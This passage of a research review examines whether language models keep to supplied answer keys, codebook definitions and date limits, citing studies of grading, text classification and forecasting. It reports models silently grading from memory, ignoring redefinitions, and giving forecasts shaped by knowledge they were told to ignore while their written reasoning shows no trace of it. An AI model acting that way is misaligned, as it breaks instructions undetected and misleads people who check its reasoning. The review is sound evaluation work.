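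Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps in all four collections. For random swaps, it narrowed the gap on PopQA but widened it on the other three. The gap widened most on SciQ, reaching 66.2 points, which means that GPT-4o scored at most 33.8% under false keys. Without reasoning, it had rejected most answers; with reasoning, it graded from memory on at least 32% of the questions. Reasoning lets the model compare the answer with the key, but also lets it recall the facts and argue against the key.

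The rest of the prompt matters too. Lee and colleagues tried two grading prompts from earlier studies, and the SciQ gap for random swaps reached 74.3 points with one of them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that earlier prompts gave graders a reference answer with little guidance on how to use it, and that the reference helped little. Its own prompts tell the grader to judge which of two answers is closer to the reference.

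### Larger models and reasoning models

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem, and their evidence supports this for model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the Qwen-2.5 models lost 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion.

The results do not support the claim for capability in general. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any collection, and at most 1.3 with plausible swaps, without an instruction limiting its sources. GPT-4o lost far more even with that instruction. With random swaps on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. The reasoning version lost no more than 7.2 in the other collections. Reasoning training was not enough by itself, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40.0 points on SciQ. But a capable reasoning model seems able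 to grade by the supplied key, which GPT-4o could not do when a prompt merely asked it to reason.

Nobody appears to have repeated the swap on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent experiment is in *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its graders check the values that an AI agent enters when it uses software, such as the vehicle number in a car-rental request. The researchers wrote the expected value into the prompt and then changed it to a wrong one. In two of three collections, the four graders then accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

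The largest of these graders was Qwen3.8-27B, so the study is weak evidence about leading models. It helps explain the results of Lee and colleagues, though. A model has no memory of the right vehicle number for an invented booking, and in such cases the graders readily followed a false key, but they resisted false keys when they had learned a competing fact.

Results from *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. It had models grade sequences of software actions, sometimes giving them the reference sequence from a different task, and measured how often they agreed with a program that used the right reference. When given the wrong reference, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, graded almost exactly as it did with none, so it seems to have disregarded it. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program 78.9% of the time on hard tasks with either the right or the wrong reference,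 and 84.6% with none.

Verma and colleagues call this "pure anchoring", meaning that Gemini relied too heavily on the reference. But if Gemini had been following the reference, it should have agreed with the program much less when given one from another task than when given the right one. Having any reference may instead have made Gemini stricter.

### Are absurd keys a fair test?

A person told that Joyce John II won the goalkeeping award would suspect a clerical error. It seems unfair to count a model as failing when it also treats that answer as a likely error, especially as the standard prompt never mentions that the key might be false.

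Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their keys can look implausible, but argue that the swaps were necessary to create a controlled conflict and that a grader's job is to mark against the key it receives, regardless of its own knowledge. They add that real keys can also conflict with a model's knowledge, because facts change over time and differ between regions.

The reply is right about adherence, but the paper's data answer the objection better. The Direct prompt said that the key might contradict GPT-4o's knowledge, so a contradiction was no reason to treat the key as mistaken, yet GPT-4o still lost 34.1 points on SciQ with random swaps. Plausible swaps don't look like clerical errors, and GPT-4o lost between 7.4 and 20.2 points on them with the Direct prompt. That range is a better guide to how it would grade with a reasonable but unfamiliar key than the headline loss of 48.7 points.

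Leakage also happens without any swap. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the only error came from the model ignoring the key. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the answer said that the two characters have no names. This is true, but the key was based on a different reading of the question. One error in 30 with ordinary keys like these does not establish a leakage rate.

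### Exams in real subjects

Studies of real exams generally use correct answer keys, so they can show how much a key changes a model's marking but cannot measure adherence to the key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of GPT-5.6 and Claude models grade answers to Taiwanese national exam questions. Lin measured agreement on a scale from 0, where the mark depends only on which model grades, to 1, where the choice of model makes no difference.

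Lin removed parts of the marking guidance for twelve of the questions. Agreement was 0.880 with the full guidance and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and the average mark rose by 7.4% of full marks. A key therefore replaces much of the standard that each model would otherwise supply. However, the six configurations that graded the answers had also written them, and real students may make different mistakes.

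Models can mark poorly even with an answer key. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models that had the mark scheme still marked too generously, and without it they barely distinguished good solutions from bad. A role definition can also distort marking. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues added a short "strict grader" preamble to the prompt for two computer-science exams. It pushed the marks of 14 of 17 open models out of the usable range, and three models stopped grading altogether.

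Law exams are the hardest case, because a question may have several acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable one and hurts when it is one of many. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer raised a model's accuracy at spotting errors from 0.645 to 0.919. When the task was to check texts against an article, adding a reference text cancelled most of the article's benefit.

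German law bars examiners from marking a defensible and well-argued solution wrong just because it departs from the model solution, according to Nagl (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade law exams. The grading prompt in *BenGER* (2026), a German law benchmark, casts the language model as a "strict but fair" marker who may use only the facts of the case, the student's answer and the model solution, but who should also give comparable credit for defensible alternatives. The marker can't recognise a defensible alternative without knowing some law that the model solution leaves out, so the prompt requires some of the knowledge that its source limit appears to exclude.

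*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss law exams, more explicitly allows the grading model to use outside knowledge to assess points in an answer that are not in the key. Its prompt instructs the model to penalise such points unless it is certain that they are legally correct and relevant, but leaves the model to decide when it is certain.

According to Nagl, BenGER's grader agreed fairly well with the average of three human markers, with a correlation of 0.76, but disagreed with them most over presentation and over results that students had reached by a different route. Nagl also describes the Polish experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which a model had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The model may have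 missed the errors or not known how heavily to count them, so the gap is not necessarily due to leakage.

Answer keys often omit how heavily to count an error. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that reached an acceptable result without citing the decisive provision. One examiner gave it 1 mark, and two others gave 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all gave it 5.5 or 6. Nagl reports that where the grading rules were silent, 22 of 26 models marked in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority one. An examining body with an unusual standard therefore has to write it into the key, because a model is otherwise likely to apply a more common one.

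A model may fill gaps in its grading guidance without saying so. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined cases in which two criteria favoured different answers and the guidance gave no way to choose between them. In 29.8% of these cases, GPT-6.1-sol did not state the assumptions its verdict needed. If the guidance included a rule for such conflicts, such as referring them to a person, the model would not need to supply its own.

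## Classifying texts by supplied definitions

Political scientists who turn news reports into data work from a codebook, a manual that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. The codebook is a source limit on meaning, so the coder should apply its definition of a word like "protest" rather than the everyday sense. A language model given the same manual has a knowledge conflict wherever the two senses differ. It usually replies with a single label, so any leakage of the everyday sense into its decision goes unreported.

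Codebooks can define the same word very differently. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared the definitions of protest in four real codebooks. One, from a project that records armed conflict worldwide, requires at least three participants and excludes hunger strikes, online protests and events where the protesters turn violent. Another, from a project that counts crowds in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent and online protests. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows could therefore count as a protest in the second dataset but not in the first, and neither classification would be more accurate.

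Human coders learning to label protests ask whether a labour strike counts, or how many people have to take part. A language model returns a plausible label without this clarification, even if the prompt gives no definition beyond the word "protest". Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure".

### Seven tests of whether a model uses its codebook

In their earlier *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith devised seven tests for this problem. Four of them need no texts that people have already labelled, so a researcher can run them at the start of a project. They check whether the model

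- returns only labels that exist in the codebook;
- names the right category when it sees a definition copied word for word;
- does the same for the codebook's own examples;
- gives the same labels when the categories appear in a different order.

A model that fails to match a copied definition to its label can't retrieve the definitions at all, so there is little point in testing whether it uses them over outside knowledge. The order test detects a different fault. The order of the entries has no meaning, so if reordering them changes the labels the model assigns, something other than the definitions is affecting its classifications.

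The other three tests need human labels. In one, the researchers add a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they add a sentence about elephants to the document. The model passes only if it is right in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. No model learns in training that mentioning an elephant rules out the category "riot", so the correct answer can only come from the codebook. The generic-label test replaces informative names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on to measure how much the model depends on the names. The swapped-label test gives each name another category's definition, so a model that follows the names will answer differently from one that follows the definitions.

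Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, did well at matching copied definitions and examples to their labels but poorly on the elephant test, and their accuracy fell when the names were generic or swapped. They could find the definitions but did not reliably apply them. In one trial, Mistral-7B classified reports of political violence better from the category names alone than from names with short definitions. It also gave a welfare label to a statement supporting education funding, although the codebook's welfare category explicitly excludes education.

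### When the definitions change places

A model that scores low on the swapped-label test might have kept to the familiar names, or it might have been confused and chosen something else. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated these outcomes in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the three datasets from *Codebook LLMs*: news articles about US protests (eight categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (twelve), and sentences from party manifestos (49).

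Write the original codebook as pairs of a label ℓ_j and a definition d_j. The researchers built a new codebook that pairs each definition d_j with the label ℓ_π(j), where π is a rearrangement that leaves no definition in its place:

π(j) ≠ j for every category j

When human coders put a text in category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) follows the supplied definition, and the answer ℓ_j matches the original label. Any other valid label counts as "other", and a reply with no valid label counts as "invalid".

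One report from Pakistan describes schoolboys who demonstrated for the release of a detained student. They were about to disperse when they met the Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade, and scuffles and firing followed. The codebook defines a violent political demonstration as a crowd that mobilises in response to a political event and at some point becomes violent. It defines a riot as a violent clash between groups that are not state forces, or as an informal crowd that becomes violent. The report fits the first definition, so its original label is VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION.

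Now suppose a rearrangement puts the demonstration definition under the label ASSASSINATION. The model should answer ASSASSINATION because the definition under that label fits the report, even though nobody in the report was assassinated. If it answers VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION, it has kept the original label. If it answers RIOT, which is what many people would call the event, the answer counts as "other".

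Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten such rearrangements. The table shows the average results.

| Dataset | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Other label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

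Adherence was close to chance. Random guessing among the eight protest labels would give the required one 12.5% of the time, more often than Mistral-7B did. Guessing among the twelve violence labels would do so 8.3% of the time.

The protest results look like leakage, because the model mostly labelled the articles by the original definitions. In the violence results, however, two-thirds of the answers matched neither the new codebook nor the old one, so the rearranged definitions affected the model's choices but did not determine them. Attributing all of these failures to learned meanings would overstate the evidence.

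A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better on two datasets in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement. It followed the supplied definition on 24.5% of the protest texts, 24.5% of the violence texts and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label on 57% of the protest texts, 45% of the violence texts and 49.5% of the manifesto sentences.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar swap on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The codebook classifies what one political actor does to another, and its categories depart from everyday usage. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. When the researchers gave the definition of a threat the name AID, a model still labelled "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas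 tree" as THREATEN. The models scored between 0.064 and 0.191 against the swapped codebook, where 1 is perfect.

More detailed guidance didn't help when the names were swapped. Adding worked examples and rules for borderline cases to short definitions raised the average score from 0.574 to 0.633 with the original names, but lowered it from 0.105 to 0.081 with swapped names.

### Why training and examples can make adherence worse

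Researchers who are unhappy with a model's labels often fine-tune it by training it further on texts that people have labelled. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's score on the violence data from 0.53 to 0.82 this way.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and then repeated the rearrangement. Both models kept the original label more often than before on all three datasets, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the supplied definitions fell on the protest data, by 3.9 points for Mistral and 3.0 for Llama. It rose by 2.0 points for Llama on the manifestos, but agreement with the original labels rose more. The other three changes in adherence were too small to distinguish from chance.

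The training data probably explain this. In ordinary labelled texts, the name and the definition lead to the same answer, so training rewards a model equally for using either and does not teach it to follow the definition when the two conflict. If an organisation fine-tunes a model on past decisions and later changes a definition, the model may keep making the old decisions.

Worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect, but researchers can use it to improve classification. Mishra and colleagues added the labelled texts most similar to the one to be classified. With 20 such examples, Mistral-7B's score on the violence data rose from 0.548 to 0.774 under the original codebook. Yet a simple vote among the labels of those 20 examples, without a language model, scored 0.760. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from copying the examples' labels.

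The researchers then swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" on the examples. Mistral-7B moved 70% of the texts it had previously put in either category to the other one. Adding the original codebook to the prompt reduced this only to 65%. The codebook had more influence on Llama-3.3-70B's labels for the manifesto sentences. A similar swap between welfare and environmental policy moved 71% of labels without the codebook and 9% with it.

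Examples can support a definition as well as override it. Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition and compared two sets of examples, one with the old labels and one relabelled to match the new codebook. The scores below measure how well Mistral-7B's answers matched the new codebook.

| Dataset | Examples with old labels | Examples with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 0.023 | 0.497 |
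| Violence in Pakistan | 0.025 | 0.704 |
| Party manifestos | 0.021 | 0.485 |

This gain is much larger than any change of wording has produced. Worked examples barely helped GPT-4o when it graded against swapped answer keys, but those examples were not chosen to resemble the case being graded. The gain doesn't prove that Mistral-7B had started to use the definitions, since copying labels from the relabelled examples would produce much the same score. Whether the model used them may not matter to someone who only needs the right labels, but it does matter for texts that resemble none of the examples, where the model has only the definition to go on.

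### Would a sensible reader follow a swapped codebook?

The objection to an absurd answer key also applies to a swapped codebook. If the definition of a demonstration appears under the heading "assassination", a model may treat it as a mistake.

Some evidence supports this reading. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and three smaller models wrong definitions of three logical relations between sentences. For example, they defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, but the smaller models answered anyway.

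The prompts also gave the models little reason to follow the swapped definitions. Mishra and colleagues' prompts cast the model as an expert political scientist and told it to read the definitions carefully and use only the provided labels, but did not warn it that a label might have an unusual meaning. A source limit that served as such a warning reduced GPT-4o's errors with swapped answer keys, but many errors remained.

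The materials also have a flaw, which He and colleagues acknowledge. Their instructions and some of their definitions still contained the original category names after the swap, so their results cannot separate the effect of familiar meanings from that of contradictions in the prompt. The same problem probably affects Mishra and colleagues, who moved the labels but left the entries unchanged. In the codebook for Pakistan, the entry for demonstrations begins "A violent political demonstration is characterized as". When this entry appears under the label ASSASSINATION, the model receives two different names for one category.

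The swap is best understood as a stress test. It shows that small open models do not reliably follow a supplied definition when its name suggests a different meaning, but the adherence rates of 3% to 13% do not predict how often a model will ignore a realistic codebook.

### Milder changes of definition

Researchers rarely give a word an unrelated meaning, such as using "assassination" for a demonstration. They more often narrow or broaden a familiar word's meaning somewhat, and models respond much better to those changes.

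Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with definitions of "toxic" online language. Some definitions count only attacks on a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, while others count anything rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They had nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, label comments from five datasets, sometimes with a definition borrowed from another dataset. The models clearly used the definitions, since narrow ones lowered the share of comments they flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13.

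However, the models had not fully used the definitions they were given. Casanova and colleagues also looked at comments that a model had mislabelled when given only the name of the task. Adding the dataset's own definition, worked examples or both corrected only 34.8% of these errors, and only 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the human labels, which are debatable for a subject like this.

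Another of their results suggests that the models' own concept of toxicity kept affecting the labels. The researchers asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). This association persisted when the prompt contained the definition. Unstated leakage would produce such a correlation, though the correlation alone doesn't prove that leakage occurred.

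A subtle change to a definition may have no effect. Mohammadi and colleagues told GPT-4 that one sentence "entails" another if the second is possibly true given the first, whereas the standard meaning is that the second must be true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with either definition. Applying the looser one should have led it to accept many more pairs as entailment and changed its score, so it probably kept using the standard meaning. The paper's other experiment, which swapped whole definitions, is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the researchers scored the answers against the old labels or the new ones.

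Simple redefinitions work better. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%. Applying a codebook entry takes more than this single substitution, because the model must weigh several conditions against a text that may describe none of them clearly.

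None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on common words that the prompt redefines, as a contract might define "Term" as the period between two dates. The model followed the stated meaning on 63.0% of items. Without the redefinition, it used the ordinary meaning on about 98%, so the definition had a large but incomplete effect. GPT-5 followed false answer keys almost perfectly, so the strongest models may do better with definitions too, but that is an untested guess.

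### What agreement with human labels can hide

Researchers usually validate a model by comparing its labels with those of human coders. But neither high agreement nor high accuracy shows that the model applied the supplied definition.

In the toxicity experiment, accuracy showed little of how the definitions affected the labels. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 82.0% with the right definition, 80.3% with no definition and 80.0% with borrowed ones, yet the borrowed definitions changed between 9% and 23% of the labels. The models' stated confidence didn't help detect these changes either, averaging between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received.

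He and colleagues found the same with the order of the entries. Reversing their detailed codebook changed the labels of 21.2% of events, but accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable.

Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the codebook may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined why Llama-3.3-70B labelled so many unexplained killings in Pakistan as assassinations. The codebook defined an assassination as a deliberate attack on a chosen victim, but under a further note, the label applied whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. The model was arguably following the note. Tai and Li first wrote clearer conditions for the "other" category, where unexplained killings belong, and then rewrote the note to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim.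 The two changes raised the score for "other" from 0.429 to 0.535 on new texts and also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B. But a change to another codebook improved Gemma's performance on one category and worsened Llama's, so researchers need to test a definition with the model that will apply it.

Human labels can also depend on rules that the codebook doesn't contain. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for European decisions. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached 0.78 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that matched the original labels very closely would have had to get part of its standard from outside the codebook.

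To find out whether a model applies a minimum of three participants, a researcher has to check how it labels protests by one or two people, but an ordinary sample of news reports may contain hardly any such protests.

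## Telling a model to ignore everything after a date

A source limit can also be a date. People who test a model's forecasting often tell it to use only knowledge available by a certain date, such as the end of 2018, and then ask about something that happened later. Anything the model learned about events after that date counts as outside knowledge.

Forecasters want a model to ignore everything after a date so they can test it on past events. The surest way to test whether a model can predict elections is to ask about future ones, but that means waiting for the results. Past events give quicker results, but the model may have learned their outcomes in training. This problem is worse for newer models, because their training text runs closer to the present and fewer past events fall outside it.

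Financial researchers have the same difficulty when they backtest a trading strategy, which means running it on old data to see what it would have earned. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, suggests that economists could also use the date limit, because a model able to simulate a past forecaster would help them compare its forecasts with human ones.

Date limits also let researchers compare a model's forecasts of events whose outcomes it was told to ignore with its forecasts of events that happened after its training text ends, whose outcomes it never learned. Other source limits rarely allow this kind of comparison. For example, nobody has a copy of GPT-4o that never learned the everyday meaning of "flood", so nobody can check how such a model would apply an insurance policy.

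A model can follow a date limit only if it can identify when each fact became available, and training text is often undated. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed the first published figures for economic growth with later revisions, whichever they asked for. It often gave the correct release dates for economic figures but was sometimes off by a few days. Even a model that follows the instruction as well as it can will therefore let some later information through.

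### Direct and indirect questions

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested date limits on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. One of its two prompts told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year, and added about anything later, "You must assume you have never learned them before." There were three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about direct facts, such as who the US president is when the limit is 2022;
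- 303 questions about word meanings, such as what "TikTok" meant around 2010, when it was only the sound of a clock;
- 689 questions where an event after the limit changes the answer but does not appear in the question.

The models succeeded on about 82.5% of the direct facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the indirect questions.

One indirect question, with a limit of 2018, is what year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The correct answer is 2020, because the Games were planned for that year until the Covid-19 pandemic delayed them to 2021. A model may have learned that the Games took place in 2021 without learning why. To answer 2020, it has to recognise that the 2021 date depends on an event after the limit, and then work out what people expected before that event. The question about the president is easier because the fact the model must ignore is the answer itself.

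Many professional judgements are more like the Olympics question. Suppose an insurer asks a model to estimate how likely a river was to overflow, using only what engineers knew before a storm. The model might not recall the flood but still treat the embankment as weak because later reports described it that way.

The scoring was generous for word meanings. The researchers used a program to measure how similar each definition was to the word's old and new meanings, and calculated

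s = similarity to old meaning / (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning)

A reply counted as a success if s was higher with the date limit than without it. A definition could pass while still describing the video app if it was slightly closer to the ticking clock meaning, so the 70.0% success rate probably overstates how often the models gave the old meaning.

### Restating the limit before answering

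Asai, Lin and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tried two short additions to the same kind of prompt. In *Self-Recall*, the model first states its date limit in a sentence. In *Question-Recall*, it first recalls facts relevant to the question that were available by that date, along with their years. The table shows how often three models then answered the indirect questions correctly.

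| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date limit only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With a plan before the answer | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads a model to retrieve facts from after the date limit and base its answer on them. GPT-4o did something similar when it graded against false answer keys. On direct facts, however, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o and Llama and slightly hurt gpt-oss-120b, so it mostly harms performance on indirect questions.

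The researchers also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 named historical events had ever occurred, with date limits set zero to nine years before each event. With a limit of 1810, for example, the correct answer is that there has been no Battle of Waterloo. The model succeeded 72.0% of the time with the date limit alone and 89.5% with both additions. The test is odd because the question itself suggests that the event happened, but the model could give the year of every event, so its failures were not due to missing knowledge.

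### Why GPT-4o scored so differently in the two papers

GPT-4o succeeded on only 14.4% of the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, while Asai and colleagues got 50.5% with the same basic prompt. Different definitions of success don't explain the gap. The earlier paper counted any changed answer as a success, while the 50.5% includes only correct answers. Under the looser rule, Asai and colleagues' figure rises to 56.7%.

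The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a date limit. The earlier paper kept a question if at least one of three checking models gave the expected answer. Suppose GPT-4o had not learned about the Olympic delay and answered 2020 both with and without the limit. Its answer would be right under the limit, but the earlier paper would count it as a failure because the answer hadn't changed. Asai and colleagues' selection excludes such cases.

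The answer format probably differed too. The earlier paper offered two answers, one for each side of the limit, so a model that started with the right present-day answer could only change to the right past one. Asai and colleagues evidently offered more choices or counted some unusable replies as changes, because their two rules gave different success rates.

On direct facts, by contrast, GPT-4o scored lower in the later paper (64.7%) than in the earlier one (85.5%). The selection may also explain this difference, since facts that every model knows are probably the hardest to ignore. Neither paper tests these explanations, so comparisons between prompts within a single paper are more reliable than the absolute success rates.

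### Pretended ignorance against real ignorance

These tests measure whether a model can give the answer that fits an earlier date. A forecaster also needs a probability unaffected by the real outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for this, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

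About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest training cutoff of any model, and about 275 after the latest. Every model was instructed to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than all the outcomes. The models therefore had to simulate ignorance of the outcomes in the first group, while those in the second came after their training data ended.

The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

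B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should not have used. A country did join, so the score was (1 − 1)² = 0. The model had no information on whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, so it used the past rate of about one signing a month and gave a probability of 67%. No country signed, so the score was (0.67 − 0)², or about 0.45.

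Without the date limit, the models scored much better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The share of this gap that the instruction closed is

share closed = (B_pretended − B_free) / (B_real − B_free)

B_free is the average score on the earlier questions without the date limit, B_pretended is the average score on the same questions with the limit, and B_real is the average score on the later questions. If these scores were 0.10, 0.17 and 0.24, the instruction would have closed half the gap between B_free and B_real.

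The real figure was 48%. It was 91% for business questions, which left a gap of only 0.010, and 33% for politics and geopolitics, which left a gap of 0.111.

A model can close part of the gap while still using what it remembers. If it remembers that an event happened but answers 80% instead of 100% to seem less certain, its score worsens from 0 to 0.04, which narrows the gap even though the forecast still came from the remembered outcome. Closing 48% of the gap therefore doesn't mean that the models set aside 48% of what they knew.

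Li and colleagues suggest that the models have more trouble ignoring elections and wars because those events receive so much coverage. This explanation for the geopolitical result remains a guess, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives some reason to doubt it. That paper asked models about 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi, and they recalled entertainment best and politics poorly. However, its questions differed from those Li and colleagues used, and a vague memory that a model can't report accurately may still shift the probability it gives.

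### Are the later questions harder?

If the later questions were harder to predict, the gap would not be evidence of leakage. Li and colleagues checked people's early forecasts on Metaculus, which scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second, a difference of 0.011. They compare this with a gap of about 0.13 for the models, but that figure appears to come from forecasts made without the date limit. With the limit, the average gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others, still about six to eight times the human gap.

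The paper doesn't discuss a difference in timing that affects the human comparison. People forecast each question soon after it opened, whereas a model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast every question as if it were the start of 2023. Events in 2025 are harder to foresee from that date than events in 2023, so some of the gap could appear without any leakage.

A comparison between two models avoids this problem. GPT-5.1's training knowledge ends in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ends around the end of that year. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions where neither model could know the outcome, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also became sharply worse around its own cutoff.

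DeepSeek-V3.2 may have benefited from knowing the outcomes and from knowing more about the months before them. The instruction ruled out both kinds of knowledge, so using either would be leakage. This is the paper's best evidence that the instruction failed, though it comes from a single pair of models.

### Clean reasoning with leaked forecasts

Leakage may not show in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' reasoning for information knowable only after the date limit. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning from reasoning models and 98.2% of the reasoning from the others. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet the gaps between pretended and real ignorance remained, at 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

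In one case, a Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024. It used earlier wars to set "a rough anchor" of 10–20%, but then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire, so the lower number scored better. The model may have had a legitimate reason to go below its starting estimate, and one case can't settle the matter. But unstated leakage would look like this, with a sensible argument and a forecast more accurate than the argument supports.

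A search for forbidden facts can also raise false alarms. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a checking model flagged a page on the usual weather in June as a leak about June 2025. The paper concedes that the absence of future facts in a model's reasoning does not rule out leakage.

### The conflicting results on reasoning models

Reasoning models did much better than other models in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* On the indirect questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, averaged over two prompts. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-4o 17%. Li and colleagues found the opposite, with a larger gap for reasoning models than for other models.

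The two papers measured different abilities. The Olympics question has a definite answer for someone in 2018, and a model can find it by using the knowledge it was told to ignore. It can recall that the pandemic delayed the Games, note that the pandemic came after 2018, and choose 2020. Reasoning helps with this, and the model passes without ignoring that knowledge.

A probability cannot be corrected this way. A model trained on reports of a war continuing through 2023 cannot easily calculate the probability it would have given at the start of that year. It can produce a plausible argument, but the later information may still affect how it weighs arguments and what number it chooses.

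Li and colleagues' measure also depends on how many outcomes a model has learned and could leak. A model that learned more could show a larger gap even if it followed the instruction equally well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that larger models memorise more and are therefore at greater risk. Li and colleagues compared only three reasoning models with six others, and the models differed in many ways besides reasoning. Their result therefore does not establish that reasoning training itself makes a model worse at ignoring what it has learned.

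GPT-5's near-perfect marking against false answer keys fits this account, because a key states the required answer and so gives the model something definite to follow. It is reasonable to trust a strong reasoning model more when the sources determine the answer than when it has to judge how likely something seemed.

### Remembered outcomes in finance

Economic data make it easy to test what a model remembers, because every month or day has an exact figure. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, in *The Memorization Problem* (2025), asked GPT-4o for past US unemployment rates, and its answers were off by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. They then told it to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for economic growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023. They put this limit in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the user's message, or both.

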